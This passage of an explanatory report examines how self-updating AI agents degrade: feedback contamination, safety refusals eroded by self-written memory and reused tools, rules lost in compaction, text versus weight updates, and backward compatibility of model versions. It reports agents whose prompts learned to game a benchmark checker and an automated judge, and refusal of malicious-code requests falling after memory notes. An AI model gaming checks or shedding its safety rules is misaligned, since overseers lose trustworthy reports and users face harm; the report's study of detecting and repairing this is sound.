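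Most of the lives with the first reader held their gains despite having even fewer lessons, which seems to count against scarcity as the cause. But those lives lasted only two weeks, and the fading occurred mainly after that. Kongsilp suggests limiting the judge that knows the true outcome to two lessons a day. If the scores still faded, scarcity would be enough to explain the decline.

### When the customer can't see the result

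The shoppers in WebShop always knew whether a purchase was right. Kongsilp also tested the third reader on τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which the agent changes bookings and orders in a database. The simulated customer sees the conversation but not the database, and often sincerely thanks the agent for work it did wrong or not at all.

The reader interpreted these customers correctly, but 80% of the lessons it accepted were still failures. Over 30 days, the larger model's success rate on all exam tasks fell from 23% to 4%. The shop's agent could fail in the same way. If it promises a refund and never sends the payment, the customer thanks it and leaves. The loop would have to check the payment record, because the customer can't report a missing payment they don't know about.

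Learning from true outcomes also went badly here. The larger model's overall success rate fell from 23% to 13%, even though every lesson came from a real success. About three quarters of those lessons concerned airlines, where the small models succeeded most often. Success on airline tasks rose from 28% to 35%, while success on telecom tasks, which the model never practised, fell from 32% to 10%. Each condition had only three lives, and Kongsilp treats changes of less than about ten points as noise, so only the telecom drop is large enough to take seriously. Every life on τ²-bench included training, so there was no control to show how much scores vary on their own.

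These experiments show how contamination can take hold, but not how often it would happen in a real product. Kongsilp chose how frequently the WebShop shoppers gave up politely, and that choice largely determined how many failures could pass as successes. Real customers may complain more, or return an unwanted item a week later. Larger models may also judge their own work better and decline more slowly, or not at all. But reading reactions is hard for larger models too. Kongsilp used a 32-billion-weight model to write and label some of the training examples, and it classified about half of its own sarcastic and politely unhappy reactions as approval.

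### Safety losses without wrong lessons

Shao and colleagues worked with much larger models and measured safety instead of skill. They tested updates to weights, memory, tools and workflows, and found that safety sometimes declined even when the system had learned nothing false.

To study changes to weights, the researchers examined models that had trained on self-generated coding and planning tasks. All of these models became less safe, even when the self-generated data contained nothing explicitly harmful. In the two models that the researchers followed for 200 training steps, safety declined gradually. Another agent, which learned to operate a computer by practising on its own recent failures, stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites.

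The memory experiment used Qwen3-Coder, a model with 480 billion weights. The agent worked through a set of software problems three times and wrote down strategies it had found useful. When the researchers then asked it to write malicious code, it refused 99.4% of the requests without those notes and 54.4% with them. The share of requests that resulted in working harmful code rose from 0.6% without the notes to 20.6% with them.

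The weights hadn't changed, and the notes were plain text about solving software problems. A reviewer could have read every line of the notes and probably would have approved them. Part of the effect may come from putting any long passage about coding before a request. Researchers could test this by comparing the results with those from unrelated notes of the same length. Either way, storing an update as readable text didn't prevent the drift.

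Shao and colleagues also wrote short histories of invented cases and ratings in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, and gave them to seven leading models. In one medical case, the history showed good ratings for reassurance, and the agent advised a patient with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Because the histories were invented, the test shows what a misleading memory can do but doesn't measure how often agents build one.

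To test tool reuse, the researchers gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. An agent could write a tool for the first task and reuse it in the second, where a security flaw in the tool would matter. On average, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool to remove names and phone numbers from customer data and later used it on medical records, where it left in ages and postal codes that could identify patients. The agents were even worse at judging other people's code. When the researchers hid malicious code in popular software projects, the most cautious of six models refused only 7.3% of those projects.

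The workflow in this research wrote three answers and then chose the most detailed one. Shao and colleagues tried a simple repair for each kind of update.

| What had changed | Repair | Measure | Before the updates | After the updates | With the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Additional safety training | Safe answers | Above 62.8% | 59.5% | 62.8% |
| Memory | Tell the agent that memories are references, not rules | Refusals of harmful coding requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
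| Outside tools | Tell the agent to check a project's safety first | Refusals of malicious projects | Not applicable | 7.3% | 69.0% |
| Workflow | Tell the choosing step to consider safety | Refusals of harmful coding requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The repair restored only about a quarter of the lost refusals for memory and workflow. The instruction about outside tools worked much better, perhaps because it applied before the agent took in the harmful code. It still let through almost a third of the malicious projects, and its value also depends on how many harmless projects the agent would now refuse.

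### Memory that loses its own rules

An agent can also get worse by forgetting. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when an agent's history outgrows the limit, software replaces the older part with a summary. Engineers call this *compaction*. The next compaction starts from that summary, so any detail left out is lost unless someone mentions it again.

Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, planted 20 unusual project decisions in a long conversation, such as a limit of seven retries where three is normal. Averaged over five runs, the model still followed 91% of them after one compaction, 62% after two, and 46% after three. It went back to the usual defaults without any sign that something was missing.

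The same researchers compressed 2,000 facts about drugs into a summary about a thirty-seventh as long, then asked the model about 20 of them. It answered eight correctly and said it didn't know the other 12. With so few questions, the share of all the facts that survived could be anywhere from about 20% to 64%. The loss is easier to notice in this test than in the other one, because a direct question reveals a missing fact, while people don't ask an agent about a rule they assume it is following.

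In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) found a steeper loss when they compressed the instructions of 20 agents in real use. Their prompt came from the coding assistant Claude Code and included an instruction to keep safety rules. Only 53% of the rules survived one compaction, and 10% survived five. Both research groups were proposing a better way to store information, so they had a reason to look for conditions in which ordinary summaries fail. But they tested different material, and both found that losses accumulated with each round.

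Summaries are easy to read, but reading one doesn't reveal what it leaves out. If a compaction turns the shop agent's rule "Never refund a purchase older than 30 days without a manager's approval" into "Follow the refund policy", someone who reads only the new version can't tell that the 30-day limit and the approval requirement are missing.

Keeping everything avoids this loss but causes others. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, tested ten memory systems over 50 simulated sessions without changing the model's weights. The table shows three of these systems, all using GPT-6 Luna.

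| How the memory works | Facts missing at the end | Drop in accuracy as similar facts accumulated | Changed facts answered with an old value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores every conversation and searches them | 0% | 37 points | 54% |
| Keeps rewriting itself to save space | 97% | 17 points | 4% |
| Lets the model manage its own notes | 9% | 3 points | 6% |

The memory that stored everything often retrieved the wrong entry, such as another person's budget or an outdated value. The model rarely replied "I don't know", though the instruction to reply with only a value discouraged that answer. Accuracy fell further when Zhu and colleagues asked for work that depended on a stored fact, such as an email to the user's gym. Most of the failed replies still looked complete.

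Letting the model manage its own notes worked well here, but the result depends heavily on the model. With the older GPT-4o mini, the same system lost 76% of its facts. Replacing the model partway through could also damage systems that rewrite their stored memories. In the worst case, a replacement removed a further 64% of the stored facts, while memories that kept the original conversations were almost unaffected. A shop that upgrades its agent's model could therefore lose customer details even if nobody edits the memory.

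### What an outside check would have caught

In every update, these systems learned from material that their earlier versions had produced or selected. A check can catch the resulting damage only if it uses answers from another source, such as a payment record or a set of conversations that staff have judged themselves.

In WebShop, such a check would have caught the sudden collapses within a day. The next morning's exam showed scores of 0 to 3, compared with about 13 before any training, but the loop kept running. A weekly exam would have exposed the problem in the self-judging runs by day 14. Under the third reader, scores fell more slowly, by about a point a day between day 14 and day 30, and only a comparison with an older score would have made the decline clear.

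Testing the model only on airline tasks would have shown an improvement while it was losing its ability to handle telecom tasks. To also catch cases where an agent stops refusing requests it used to refuse, Shao and colleagues recommend running a safety test on every change the agent makes to itself before the change takes effect.

The check on compaction can be almost mechanical. Zerhoudi and colleagues keep safety rules apart from the text to be summarised, then use software to verify that each rule is still present. If a rule is missing and there is no room to restore it, the software marks the new memory as unsafe. In their work, 96% of the rules survived five rounds of compaction. Rules can still be lost when the software that sorts the text fails to recognise them.

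After a failed check, someone should also inspect the stored evidence. If the shop restored last week's weights but left the failed conversations in the replay data, the next night's training could teach the agent the same mistakes again.

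## Are changes written in text as effective as changes to the weights, and easier to check?

When an update does harm, someone has to find and remove the faulty part. This is easier in a file of instructions, where the faulty part may be a single sentence, than in a model's weights, where it is spread across very many numbers. That is the main argument for storing lessons as text, but it matters only if a system can learn roughly the same things from text as from training. In studies comparing the two on the same tasks, text has often done surprisingly well, with some clear exceptions.

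### An edit as the reviewer sees it

Suppose the online shop's agent keeps refunding old purchases, and an engineer proposes this change:

```
File      returns.md, version 41 -> 42
Cause     23 wrong refunds last week, all on purchases over 30 days old
  - If the customer is unhappy with an item, offer a refund.
  + Look up the purchase date before discussing a refund.
  + If the purchase is more than 30 days old, refuse the refund.
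Test      400 stored conversations: 31 fixed, 4 newly wrong
Approval  pending
To undo   restore version 41
```

The reviewer opens the four newly wrong conversations and finds that all four customers had faulty goods still under guarantee. She can see that the new version turns them away because its last line has no exception for faults. She adds one, and the engineer runs the test again.

If the shop had trained the weights on the same 23 conversations, the test might have shown the same four regressions. But the reviewer would have had no line to amend, so she could only have asked for more training examples about faulty goods and another training run, which might have changed something else.

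Akhtyamov, whose credit-screening simulation compared gated and ungated loops, applies this difference to regulated companies. Supervisors expect a change to have a cause, a test, an approver and a way to undo it. Akhtyamov says a weight update naturally supplies none of these, because nobody can divide it into named changes. That goes a little too far, since a company could attach a reason, a test result, a signature and a saved copy of the old weights to the update as a whole. But it couldn't approve some of the lessons in the update and reject others.

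In Akhtyamov's design, the software writes a record before it deploys any edit. Each record contains digital fingerprints of the harness before and after the edit and links to the previous record, so deleting or reordering records breaks the chain. All 43,814 records from the simulation passed a check of this chain.

Written changes also let a reader notice when software has learned to pass a test without learning to do the task. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) describes a coding agent whose instructions grew from 5 lines to 103 and then 195 as software revised them. The added lessons named individual benchmark tasks and gave exact file paths, and one listed the words that the benchmark's checker looked for in the output. Anyone who read that line would be suspicious of the score, whereas the same shortcut could go unseen in trained weights.

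### Rules learned at a simulated bank

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) measured how much an agent can learn from written rules while its weights stay fixed. The agent handled 97 customer-service tasks at a simulated bank, with another language model playing the customer. A task counted as solved only if the bank's database ended up in the right state. The agent started without the bank's rules and had to search for them in about 700 policy documents.

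Each agent attempted all 97 tasks in each of four rounds. After a conversation, it could save a rule for what to do in a given situation, then search its saved rules later. In one version of the experiment, the agent learned only whether it had succeeded. In another, it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure.

| Model and feedback | Tasks solved, round 1 | Tasks solved, round 4 | Success rate over all rounds |
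|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, no memory | 6 | No clear change | 6.4% |
| Mistral Large, pass or fail | 5 | 14 | 10.3% |
| Mistral Large, corrections | 9 | 23 | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no memory | 22 | No clear change | 24.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, corrections | 26 | 48 | 39.7% |

Pass-or-fail verdicts raised Mistral Large's success to 1.6 times the baseline, and corrections raised it to 2.6 times. Corrections also helped the much stronger Sonnet 5, so the rules weren't only making up for a weak model.

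The experiment favored the agent in two ways. The feedback it received was always right, whereas the shop's star ratings reward wrong refunds. Every task also came back three times, so the agent was certain to get another chance to use a rule written after a failure. The rules apparently did little for other tasks. By the time the agent reached the last tasks of round 1, its memory held lessons from most of the others, yet it did about as well in that round as an agent with no memory. Tablan and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark, in which each task depends on its own rule. They work for the company that makes the memory system, and they ran each condition only once.

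Even with these advantages, the agents often failed. Mistral Large received the correct actions after every failure but still failed 74 of the 97 tasks in the last round. It may not have found the right rule, or it may have found the rule but failed to apply it. Applying the rules is certainly a problem on this benchmark, since the best models solved only about 40% of the tasks even when other researchers put the relevant policy documents directly into the prompt.

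A practical advantage of written rules over weights is that a different model can read them. With Sonnet 5's saved rules, Mistral Large succeeded 28.9% of the time, which was more than even in its last round with its own rules. Mistral Large's rules also raised Sonnet 5's success rate from 24.8% to 31.4%. These were the same 97 tasks as before, though, so the result doesn't show that the rules would help with new ones.

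### Editing a prompt against training the weights

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) includes a comparison with training a model's weights, which Tablan and colleagues didn't make. GEPA is a program that improves the prompts in an AI system. It runs a prompt on a few tasks, then shows a language model the prompt, the system's work, the scores and any written feedback, such as an error message. The model proposes a new prompt. If the new prompt scores higher on the same tasks, GEPA tests it on a larger validation set and keeps it as a candidate for further revision.

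GEPA can revise any prompt that does best on at least one validation task, not just the prompt with the best average, so it can keep a lesson that helps with an unusual case. On four tasks, this raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points when GEPA always revised the prompt with the best average.

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, on the same small model, Qwen3 8B. GRPO used 24,000 attempts at each task, and GEPA used far fewer.

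| Task | Before | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's lead, in points | GEPA's attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: questions that need several documents | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | +19.0 | 6,871 |
| HoVer: checking claims against documents | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | +13.7 | 7,051 |
| PUPA: delegating work without leaking private data | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | +5.2 | 2,426 |
| IFBench: following precise instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | +2.7 | 3,593 |
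| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | +0.7 | 1,839 |
| AIME-2025: competition maths | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | −6.0 | 1,839 |

The paper's figure of "up to 35x fewer" attempts counts only those GEPA needed to find its best prompt. By the total budgets in the table, GEPA used 3 to 13 times fewer attempts. Most of GEPA's attempts went into choosing among prompts, and it learned from only 79 to 737 of them. That matters to a shop that has a few hundred judged conversations and could not supply 24,000.

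The two methods received different information, so their results don't isolate the effect of changing text rather than weights. GRPO learned from a score, while GEPA could also read why an answer had failed. If the shop tells an engineer "wrong refund, the purchase was four months old", the engineer learns more than from a score of zero, whether the lesson is then stored in text or in weights. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) therefore treats the quality of the feedback and the behaviour each method can reach as separate possible explanations, which researchers still have to test.

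GRPO beat GEPA only on AIME-2025, a competition maths test, where a description of the task presumably helps least. The test has only 30 problems, so the six-point gap is about two problems. GEPA also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's score on it from 49.3 to 59.3, so better instructions can help even there. Because OpenAI doesn't publish GPT-4.1 Mini's weights, an outside company couldn't have run GRPO on that model.

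### Longer notes work better

GEPA's prompts are fairly short, but *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that an agent does better with a long, detailed playbook. In its method, ACE, a language model attempts a task, reviews the attempt and writes a few lessons. Each lesson gets an identifier and counters for how often it helped or harmed. Ordinary software then adds the lessons to the playbook and removes duplicates, so the model never rewrites the whole text.

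The last step guards against a failure Zhang and colleagues observed in an older method, which had the model rewrite all its notes after every task. In one rewrite, the model cut its notes from 18,282 tokens to 122, and accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had scored with no notes.

On AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps such as email, ACE raised DeepSeek-V3.1's average score from 42.4 to 59.4, while GEPA raised it to 46.4. ACE took about 2.6 hours and 357 attempts, compared with 15 hours and 1,434 attempts for GEPA. ACE still scored 57.2 without the correct answers, because the agent could see whether its code ran.

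ACE did worse when it had no outside signal that it had made a mistake. On a financial task that involved labeling terms in company reports, accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3% when ACE learned as it worked, without the right answers. A bad signal also corrupted the refund agent's memory, and text is no better protected against this than weights are.

*Memento-Skills* (2026) describes an agent that keeps each skill in a folder of written instructions and code. After a failure, a language model decides which skill was to blame and rewrites it. The system then makes up a test case and restores the old version if the new one fails. Compared with a version that didn't revise its skills, the agent's accuracy was 13.7 points higher on GAIA, a test for general assistants, and 20.8 points higher on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions. A person can read every skill but can't see why the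 agent used a particular one, because a separately trained model makes that choice.

Neither ACE's main experiments nor this comparison included a model with retrained weights. They show that a good way of keeping notes works better than a poor one, but provide little evidence about whether notes are more effective than training.

### Tasks where text fell short

Results from later tests of GEPA have varied widely. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) found that it raised a DeepSeek model's score on MATH-500, a set of school and competition problems, from 85.2% to 90.8%. The new prompt told the model to give only the final answer and explained the expected format, such as exact values instead of decimals. Much of the gain came from answers that had been nearly right, so the model may not have become any better at maths.

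In *MAGE* (2026), GEPA's prompts scored 34.0% on new examples after training on only 30, while the original prompt scored 62.4%. The paper attributes the drop to a few similar failures that pushed the prompt towards a narrow strategy. A fixed prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning scored 70.0% without any search.

*Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) tried to stop Qwen3-8B from endorsing users' actions more readily than people do. GEPA could score about 8,000 answers in its search for a better instruction, but it found none that beat the original. A better instruction may still exist, but the result fits Akhtyamov's concession that an agent restricted to text edits can't learn anything that text can't express. If the base model can't do a task, somebody has to change the model.

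Training the weights has also worked better than the alternatives. *AgentOdyssey* (2026) compared ways for the small model Qwen3-4B to learn while playing a text adventure. The agent that trained its weights on its own experience and also kept a short-term memory made the most progress, but its answers to questions about the game got worse. On a harder game with more capable models, weight training wasn't the best method. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark in which stored memories worked better than weight updates, and the trained models forgot more as the interaction went on.

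For the shop, this evidence favours changing the text. A returns policy is easy to state, the base model can already look up a date, and a few hundred judged cases are enough to revise a prompt. The case for training is stronger when the shop wants a skill or disposition that nobody can put into words, such as telling a customer firmly that she is wrong.

### Readable is not the same as predictable

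Readable text can still have effects that no reviewer would expect, like the coding notes that weakened an agent's refusals. In a more extreme case, Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA in reverse to search for harmless-looking text that would make a model fail. The result was trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins, mixed in with the usual instructions. On the 30 problems of AIME-2025, with five attempts at each, the trivia cut GPT-5 Mini's success rate from 76% to 10%. The model copied the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of filling in its answer.

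GEPA found that text by searching, and an engineer would be unlikely to write it by chance. But an edit can also mislead without such a search. Wahi reports that in one production system, a revised prompt raised the pass rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision at identifying defects stayed the same. The revised prompt used vocabulary that the automated judge scored higher.

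Training offers a form of control here that text editing lacks. A trainer can penalise a model for moving away from its old answers, and a common measure of that movement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = Σ π_new(y | x) · ln[π_new(y | x) / π_old(y | x)]

The sum runs over every possible answer y to a request x, and π is the probability that each version gives that answer. Suppose the shop's agent used to grant a certain kind of refund 20% of the time and now grants it 40% of the time. The divergence is 0.4 · ln 2 + 0.6 · ln 0.75, or about 0.10, and with no change it would be 0. Wahi points out that a limit on how many words an engineer may edit doesn't similarly limit how much the answers change, because one line can change them a great deal and a long addition can change almost nothing. To compare the answers before and after a text edit, the shop has to run both versions.

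The effect of an instruction also depends on the model that reads it. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) used GEPA to write prompts for DeepSeek-V3.2, which then scored 100% on an algebra test. On the same test, GLM 5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both did better with a human-written prompt. The reported scores are consistent with only 36 questions per test, so chance could explain small differences. Agrawal and colleagues found that prompts transferred better between models. Prompts written for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 points for prompts written for GPT-4.1 Mini itself.

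For the same reason, a provider's update to a rented model can change what an unedited instruction does. Akhtyamov's log can't prevent this, since it records changes to the harness, not to the provider's model. Akhtyamov recommends keeping the model version and its settings fixed where the provider allows it, recording what the agent's tools returned, and regularly sending the same set of test requests to see whether the answers change.

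Text also gets harder to check as it gets longer. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) produced learned notes of between 1,500 and 86,000 tokens, depending on the task. The longest would be roughly 65,000 words, which takes more than four hours to read. A reviewer can still read each new edit in a minute, but she can't check it against everything already there. Suppose the shop's playbook has a rule on line 40 to refuse late refunds and another on line 2,900 to always keep loyal customers happy. Each may have looked sensible when somebody approved it, but they conflict when a loyal customer asks for a late refund.

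### Weight updates that a reviewer could handle

Some of the advantages of text come from keeping changes small, separate and removable, and changes to weights can be all three. One approach is to leave the base model alone and train only adapters, as in the year of nightly shopping lessons. *PEAM* (2026) gives a Minecraft agent a separate adapter for each category of skill, so training one can't overwrite another. A shop that did the same could remove its refunds adapter without affecting warranties. The reviewer still couldn't read the adapter, but she would know what it was for and could test the agent with and without it.

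In *Parametric Skills* (2026), a person or an agent writes a skill in ordinary language, and a second network converts it into an adapter in one step, with no training run. If the skill is wrong, somebody can correct the text and convert it again. The experiments so far are small, and a reviewer who approves the text still has to test whether the adapter does what the text describes. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) describes a cycle, so far only proposed, in which lessons would enter the weights only after repeated verification and would return to text for inspection if they failed.

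Another approach separates the model that learns from the model that serves customers. *SoftModel* (Xie, 2026) describes networks that keep training, and grow new parts, in a working copy. New parts have no effect on the output at first. The working copy replaces the served version only if it scores strictly higher on recent examples kept out of training. The shop's customers would never deal with a half-trained agent, but a higher score can still be luck, as it was for the maths agents that kept useless edits. Xie works alone and mostly with small networks, so it is unclear how well the method would work for a large language model.

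*In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a different objection to weight updates, which it calls "loss of certification". After a company releases a model, it collects test reports, security reviews and perhaps an outside approval, all for one exact file. Any ordinary weight update produces a different file, so the company has to collect them again.

Their solution uses the rounding in compressed models. A 4-bit model stores each weight as one of 16 values, multiplied by a scale that a block of weights shares. Suppose three neighbouring values are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The file then holds 0.3 for every original weight between 0.25 and 0.35, and the model can use any number in that range without contradicting the file. Liu and colleagues put new knowledge into this gap:

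weight in use = stored weight + M · tanh(u)

Training adjusts u, and M is the largest move that stays within the gap. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, training cannot move the weight outside the gap. For example, if training moves the weight from 0.3 to 0.33, rounding returns it to 0.3. The update is stored in a separate file, and subtracting it restores the released model exactly.

This method taught published versions of Qwen3 and Gemma models between 83% and 99% of a set of real facts. But over a cycle of six updates, scores fell by 3.0 to 4.7 points on three general tests and by 13.7 points on a fourth, HellaSwag. A company could get the same exact rollback by keeping an ordinary adapter next to the released file. Liu and colleagues compared the two approaches and found that confining the update to the gaps made the model forget less of what it knew in other areas in all 16 runs where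 training had settled.

The old test reports may not apply to the updated model, because it behaves differently even though the released file is intact. The same is true after a text edit. GPT-5 Mini's weights were identical before and after somebody mentioned honey and dolphins, so a certificate for those weights would not have covered the drop to 10%. The shop therefore has to rerun its tests after either kind of update, but if they fail after a text edit, it has a better chance of knowing which line to change.

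## What do users and regulators need to know about a change?

A shop that reruns its tests after an update finds out whether its agent has improved on average. The staff who work with the agent also need to know where it now fails, because they decide every day which of its answers to check. A regulator that approved one version of a system instead has to decide which later versions that approval still covers.

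### A better system can make a worse team

People learn from experience when to rely on a system. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) describes how this experience carries over from one task to the next. Someone who has seen a system do well may expect too much of it on a quite different task.

Suppose an employee at the online shop reviews the agent's refund decisions before any money goes out. The agent gets 90 of every 100 cases right, and she has learned that the ten failures all involve faulty goods. She decides those ten herself and approves the rest. If she decides them correctly, all 100 customers get the right decision.

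An update then raises the agent's accuracy to 92. These are the same 100 cases under both versions:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 85 | 5 |
| **Old version wrong** | 7 | 3 |

The employee doesn't know about the update, so she still decides the faulty goods herself and approves everything else. The five new errors are among the cases she approves, so the team's total falls from 100 to 95, even though the agent's own total rises by two. The loss doesn't depend on how well she judges faulty goods, since she decides those ten cases both before and after the update.

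Researchers call the five new errors *negative flips* and the seven corrected cases *positive flips*. The change in accuracy reflects only the difference between the two. An update with eight negative flips and ten positive ones would also raise accuracy to 92, but all eight errors would be in cases the employee approves without checking.

Whether she can recover depends on what the five cases have in common. If all five are gifts returned by the recipient, the engineer can tell her which cases to check in one sentence, but if they have nothing in common, no notice can tell her where to look.

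### The experiment with Marvin

*Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) introduced the idea that an update can be more or less compatible with what users have already learned. A shorter account of the same work, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), describes their experiment. Paid online workers played a game in which they sorted 150 objects into defective and not defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. The researchers generated the right answers at random, so the workers couldn't become experts in the task and could only learn when to believe Marvin, which failed on objects with certain visible features, such as blue squares.

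For each object, a worker could accept Marvin's answer or have the right answer computed. Accepting a correct answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one lost 16 cents, and computing earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so a worker who accepted every answer would earn 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents on average. To make money, workers had to learn where Marvin failed.

After 75 objects, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. Some workers got a compatible update, which failed on only part of the old group, such as small blue squares. Others got an incompatible update, which made errors the old version had not made. The compatible update improved the teams' results, but the incompatible one left teams worse off than those whose Marvin stayed at 80%, because the workers had to learn the new pattern of failures.

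In the worst case, an update can eliminate most of a worker's earnings in the game. A worker who knows exactly where the old Marvin fails accepts 80 of every 100 answers, all correct, and earns $3.20. Suppose the new version's 15 errors are all among those 80. Until she notices, she accepts 65 correct answers and 15 wrong ones, and earns $2.60 − $2.40 = $0.20. If the 15 errors are instead all among the 20 answers she already rejects, she still earns $3.20, and $3.40 once she learns which extra answers she can accept.

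The workers had unusually good conditions for relearning because the game immediately showed them the result of each decision. But an employee who approves a wrong refund may never find out it was wrong.

Bansal and colleagues also measured how compatible ordinary retraining is. Their compatibility score is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right:

C = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version gets right)

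In the shop's example, C is 85/90, or 94%. The researchers trained one set of models on 200 examples and another on 5,000 to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital. For simple models of hospital deaths, the larger training set raised AUC from 0.68 to 0.77, but C was only 40%. The model trained on more examples was better overall but failed on most of the cases that the other had got right. A model trained on 200 examples is a weak starting point, so two mature versions of a product would probably agree more often.

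Their remedy is to add a penalty for new errors to the training objective:

L_c = L + λ · D

L is the usual training loss, and D is the same loss counted only on examples that the old model got right. A larger λ penalizes the new model more heavily for errors on those examples. In the tests, a moderate λ improved compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but raising it further sacrificed much more accuracy for each gain in compatibility.

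### Can users tell that something changed?

Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023), in *What Lies Beneath?*, tested whether people notice an unannounced update. They asked 252 people to identify soldiers in American Civil War portraits using face recognition. Each person did eight searches, and each search randomly used either a Microsoft model from 2017 or a much better one from 2021. After each search but the first, participants said whether the model was the same as in the previous search.

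People judged correctly whether the model had changed 48.87% of the time, which is about chance. When it had changed, 57% said so, but 62% also said so when it hadn't. Nearly every search used a different portrait, and people apparently mistook a harder or easier photo for a different model. Whether users complain that "the AI has changed" is therefore weak evidence of whether it has.

The new model found 76% of the correct matches in a benchmark, compared with 54% for the old one, and returned about 20 candidates per search instead of 378. Yet when a correct match appeared in the search results, people identified it 62.6% of the time with the new model, up only from 56.1%, and their rate of false identifications didn't clearly change. Mohanty and colleagues call the improvement minimal, which may be too harsh because they counted only matches that appeared in the results, and the new model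 put more of them there. Multiplying the benchmark rate by the identification rate gives a rough estimate of the share of all matches people found, which is 30% with the old model and 48% with the new.

Unlike the participants in the experiment with Marvin, these participants hadn't used either model for long, so they had no habits for the update to disrupt. The experiment shows that people may not take full advantage of a model's improvement, but it doesn't test the harm from incompatible updates.

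### Reducing negative flips in language models

*Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) extended the measurement of negative flips to language tasks and found them even when a model's training changed only slightly. It tested two remedies, distillation and ensembles. In distillation, the new model learns partly by imitating the old model's answers. An ensemble combines the answers of several models so that one model's peculiarities matter less, but the company must run all of them for each request.

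Mixing the old and new models' weights avoids that expense. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) moved the new model's weights part of the way back towards the old model's. On text classification, this cut negative flips by up to a factor of three and kept the new model's accuracy.

Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, studied updates to the base model beneath an adapter. When a company replaces the base model, it has to train the adapter again, and answers change. In the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, accuracy on a test of choosing sentence endings rose only from 72.7% to 72.9%, but about one answer in five changed between right and wrong. Of all answers, 10.3% went from right to wrong, so about 10.4% must have gone from wrong to right.

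The method trains an additional "compatibility adapter". Where this adapter predicts the next piece of text correctly, it learns to follow the new model, and otherwise it learns to follow the old one. The table compares an ordinary update with one that uses the method.

| Update | Test | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: with method | Negative flips: ordinary | Negative flips: with method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
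| Llama 1 to 2 | Sentence endings | 72.9% | 79.5% | 10.3% | 6.1% |
| Llama 1 to 2 | School maths | 33.1% | 36.7% | 8.5% | 7.6% |
| Phi 1.5 to 2 | Sentence endings | 78.0% | 77.9% | 3.1% | 3.3% |
| Phi 1.5 to 2 | School maths | 48.2% | 50.7% | 5.9% | 4.2% |
| Phi 1 to 1.5 | School maths | 30.0% | 27.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

Accuracy usually went up, so compatibility doesn't have to reduce quality. Part of the fall in negative flips comes from that gain, because a model that makes fewer errors has fewer chances to make new ones. But in the first row, negative flips fell by 41%, while errors of all kinds fell by only 24%. The method did worst in the last row, where accuracy fell by three points and flips hardly changed. Phi 1 solved only 3.4% of the maths problems, so it had little worth imitating.

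Echterhoff and colleagues argue that a change from one wrong answer to another can matter too. A shop employee who knows that the agent always overstates delivery times can subtract two days. If an update makes the agent understate them instead, its accuracy is the same, but subtracting two days now makes the error larger.

A company could also keep the old version running and send it the requests that the new one is likely to handle worse. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) looked for a way to identify those requests in six updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The signals they tried included the new model's confidence and how far the two versions' probabilities for an answer differed. No signal was best on every task. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simple maths, while comparisons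 between the versions helped more often on code and hard maths.

Most signals also weakened under realistic conditions. On one multiple-choice test, confidence ranked a negative flip above another case 82% to 85% of the time when the researchers considered only questions the old model had answered correctly. A deployed system lacks information about which questions those are, and without it the figure fell to between 59% and 63%.

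Sheng and Lu then simulated sending the riskiest 10% of requests to the old model. Only one of the three cases they highlight produced a clear net gain, of three problems out of 164 programming problems, or 1.8 points. Using the old model repaired five flips but lost two answers that the new model had got right. They chose the signal after seeing the results, so a company that had to choose beforehand might not gain anything. The signals also require access to a model's internal probabilities or weights, which a customer of a hosted model usually doesn't have.

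### Silent changes to hosted models

A company that rents a hosted model may not learn when the provider changes it. The best-known attempt to measure such changes dates from July 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared OpenAI's March and June versions of GPT-4. Accuracy on questions about whether a number was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

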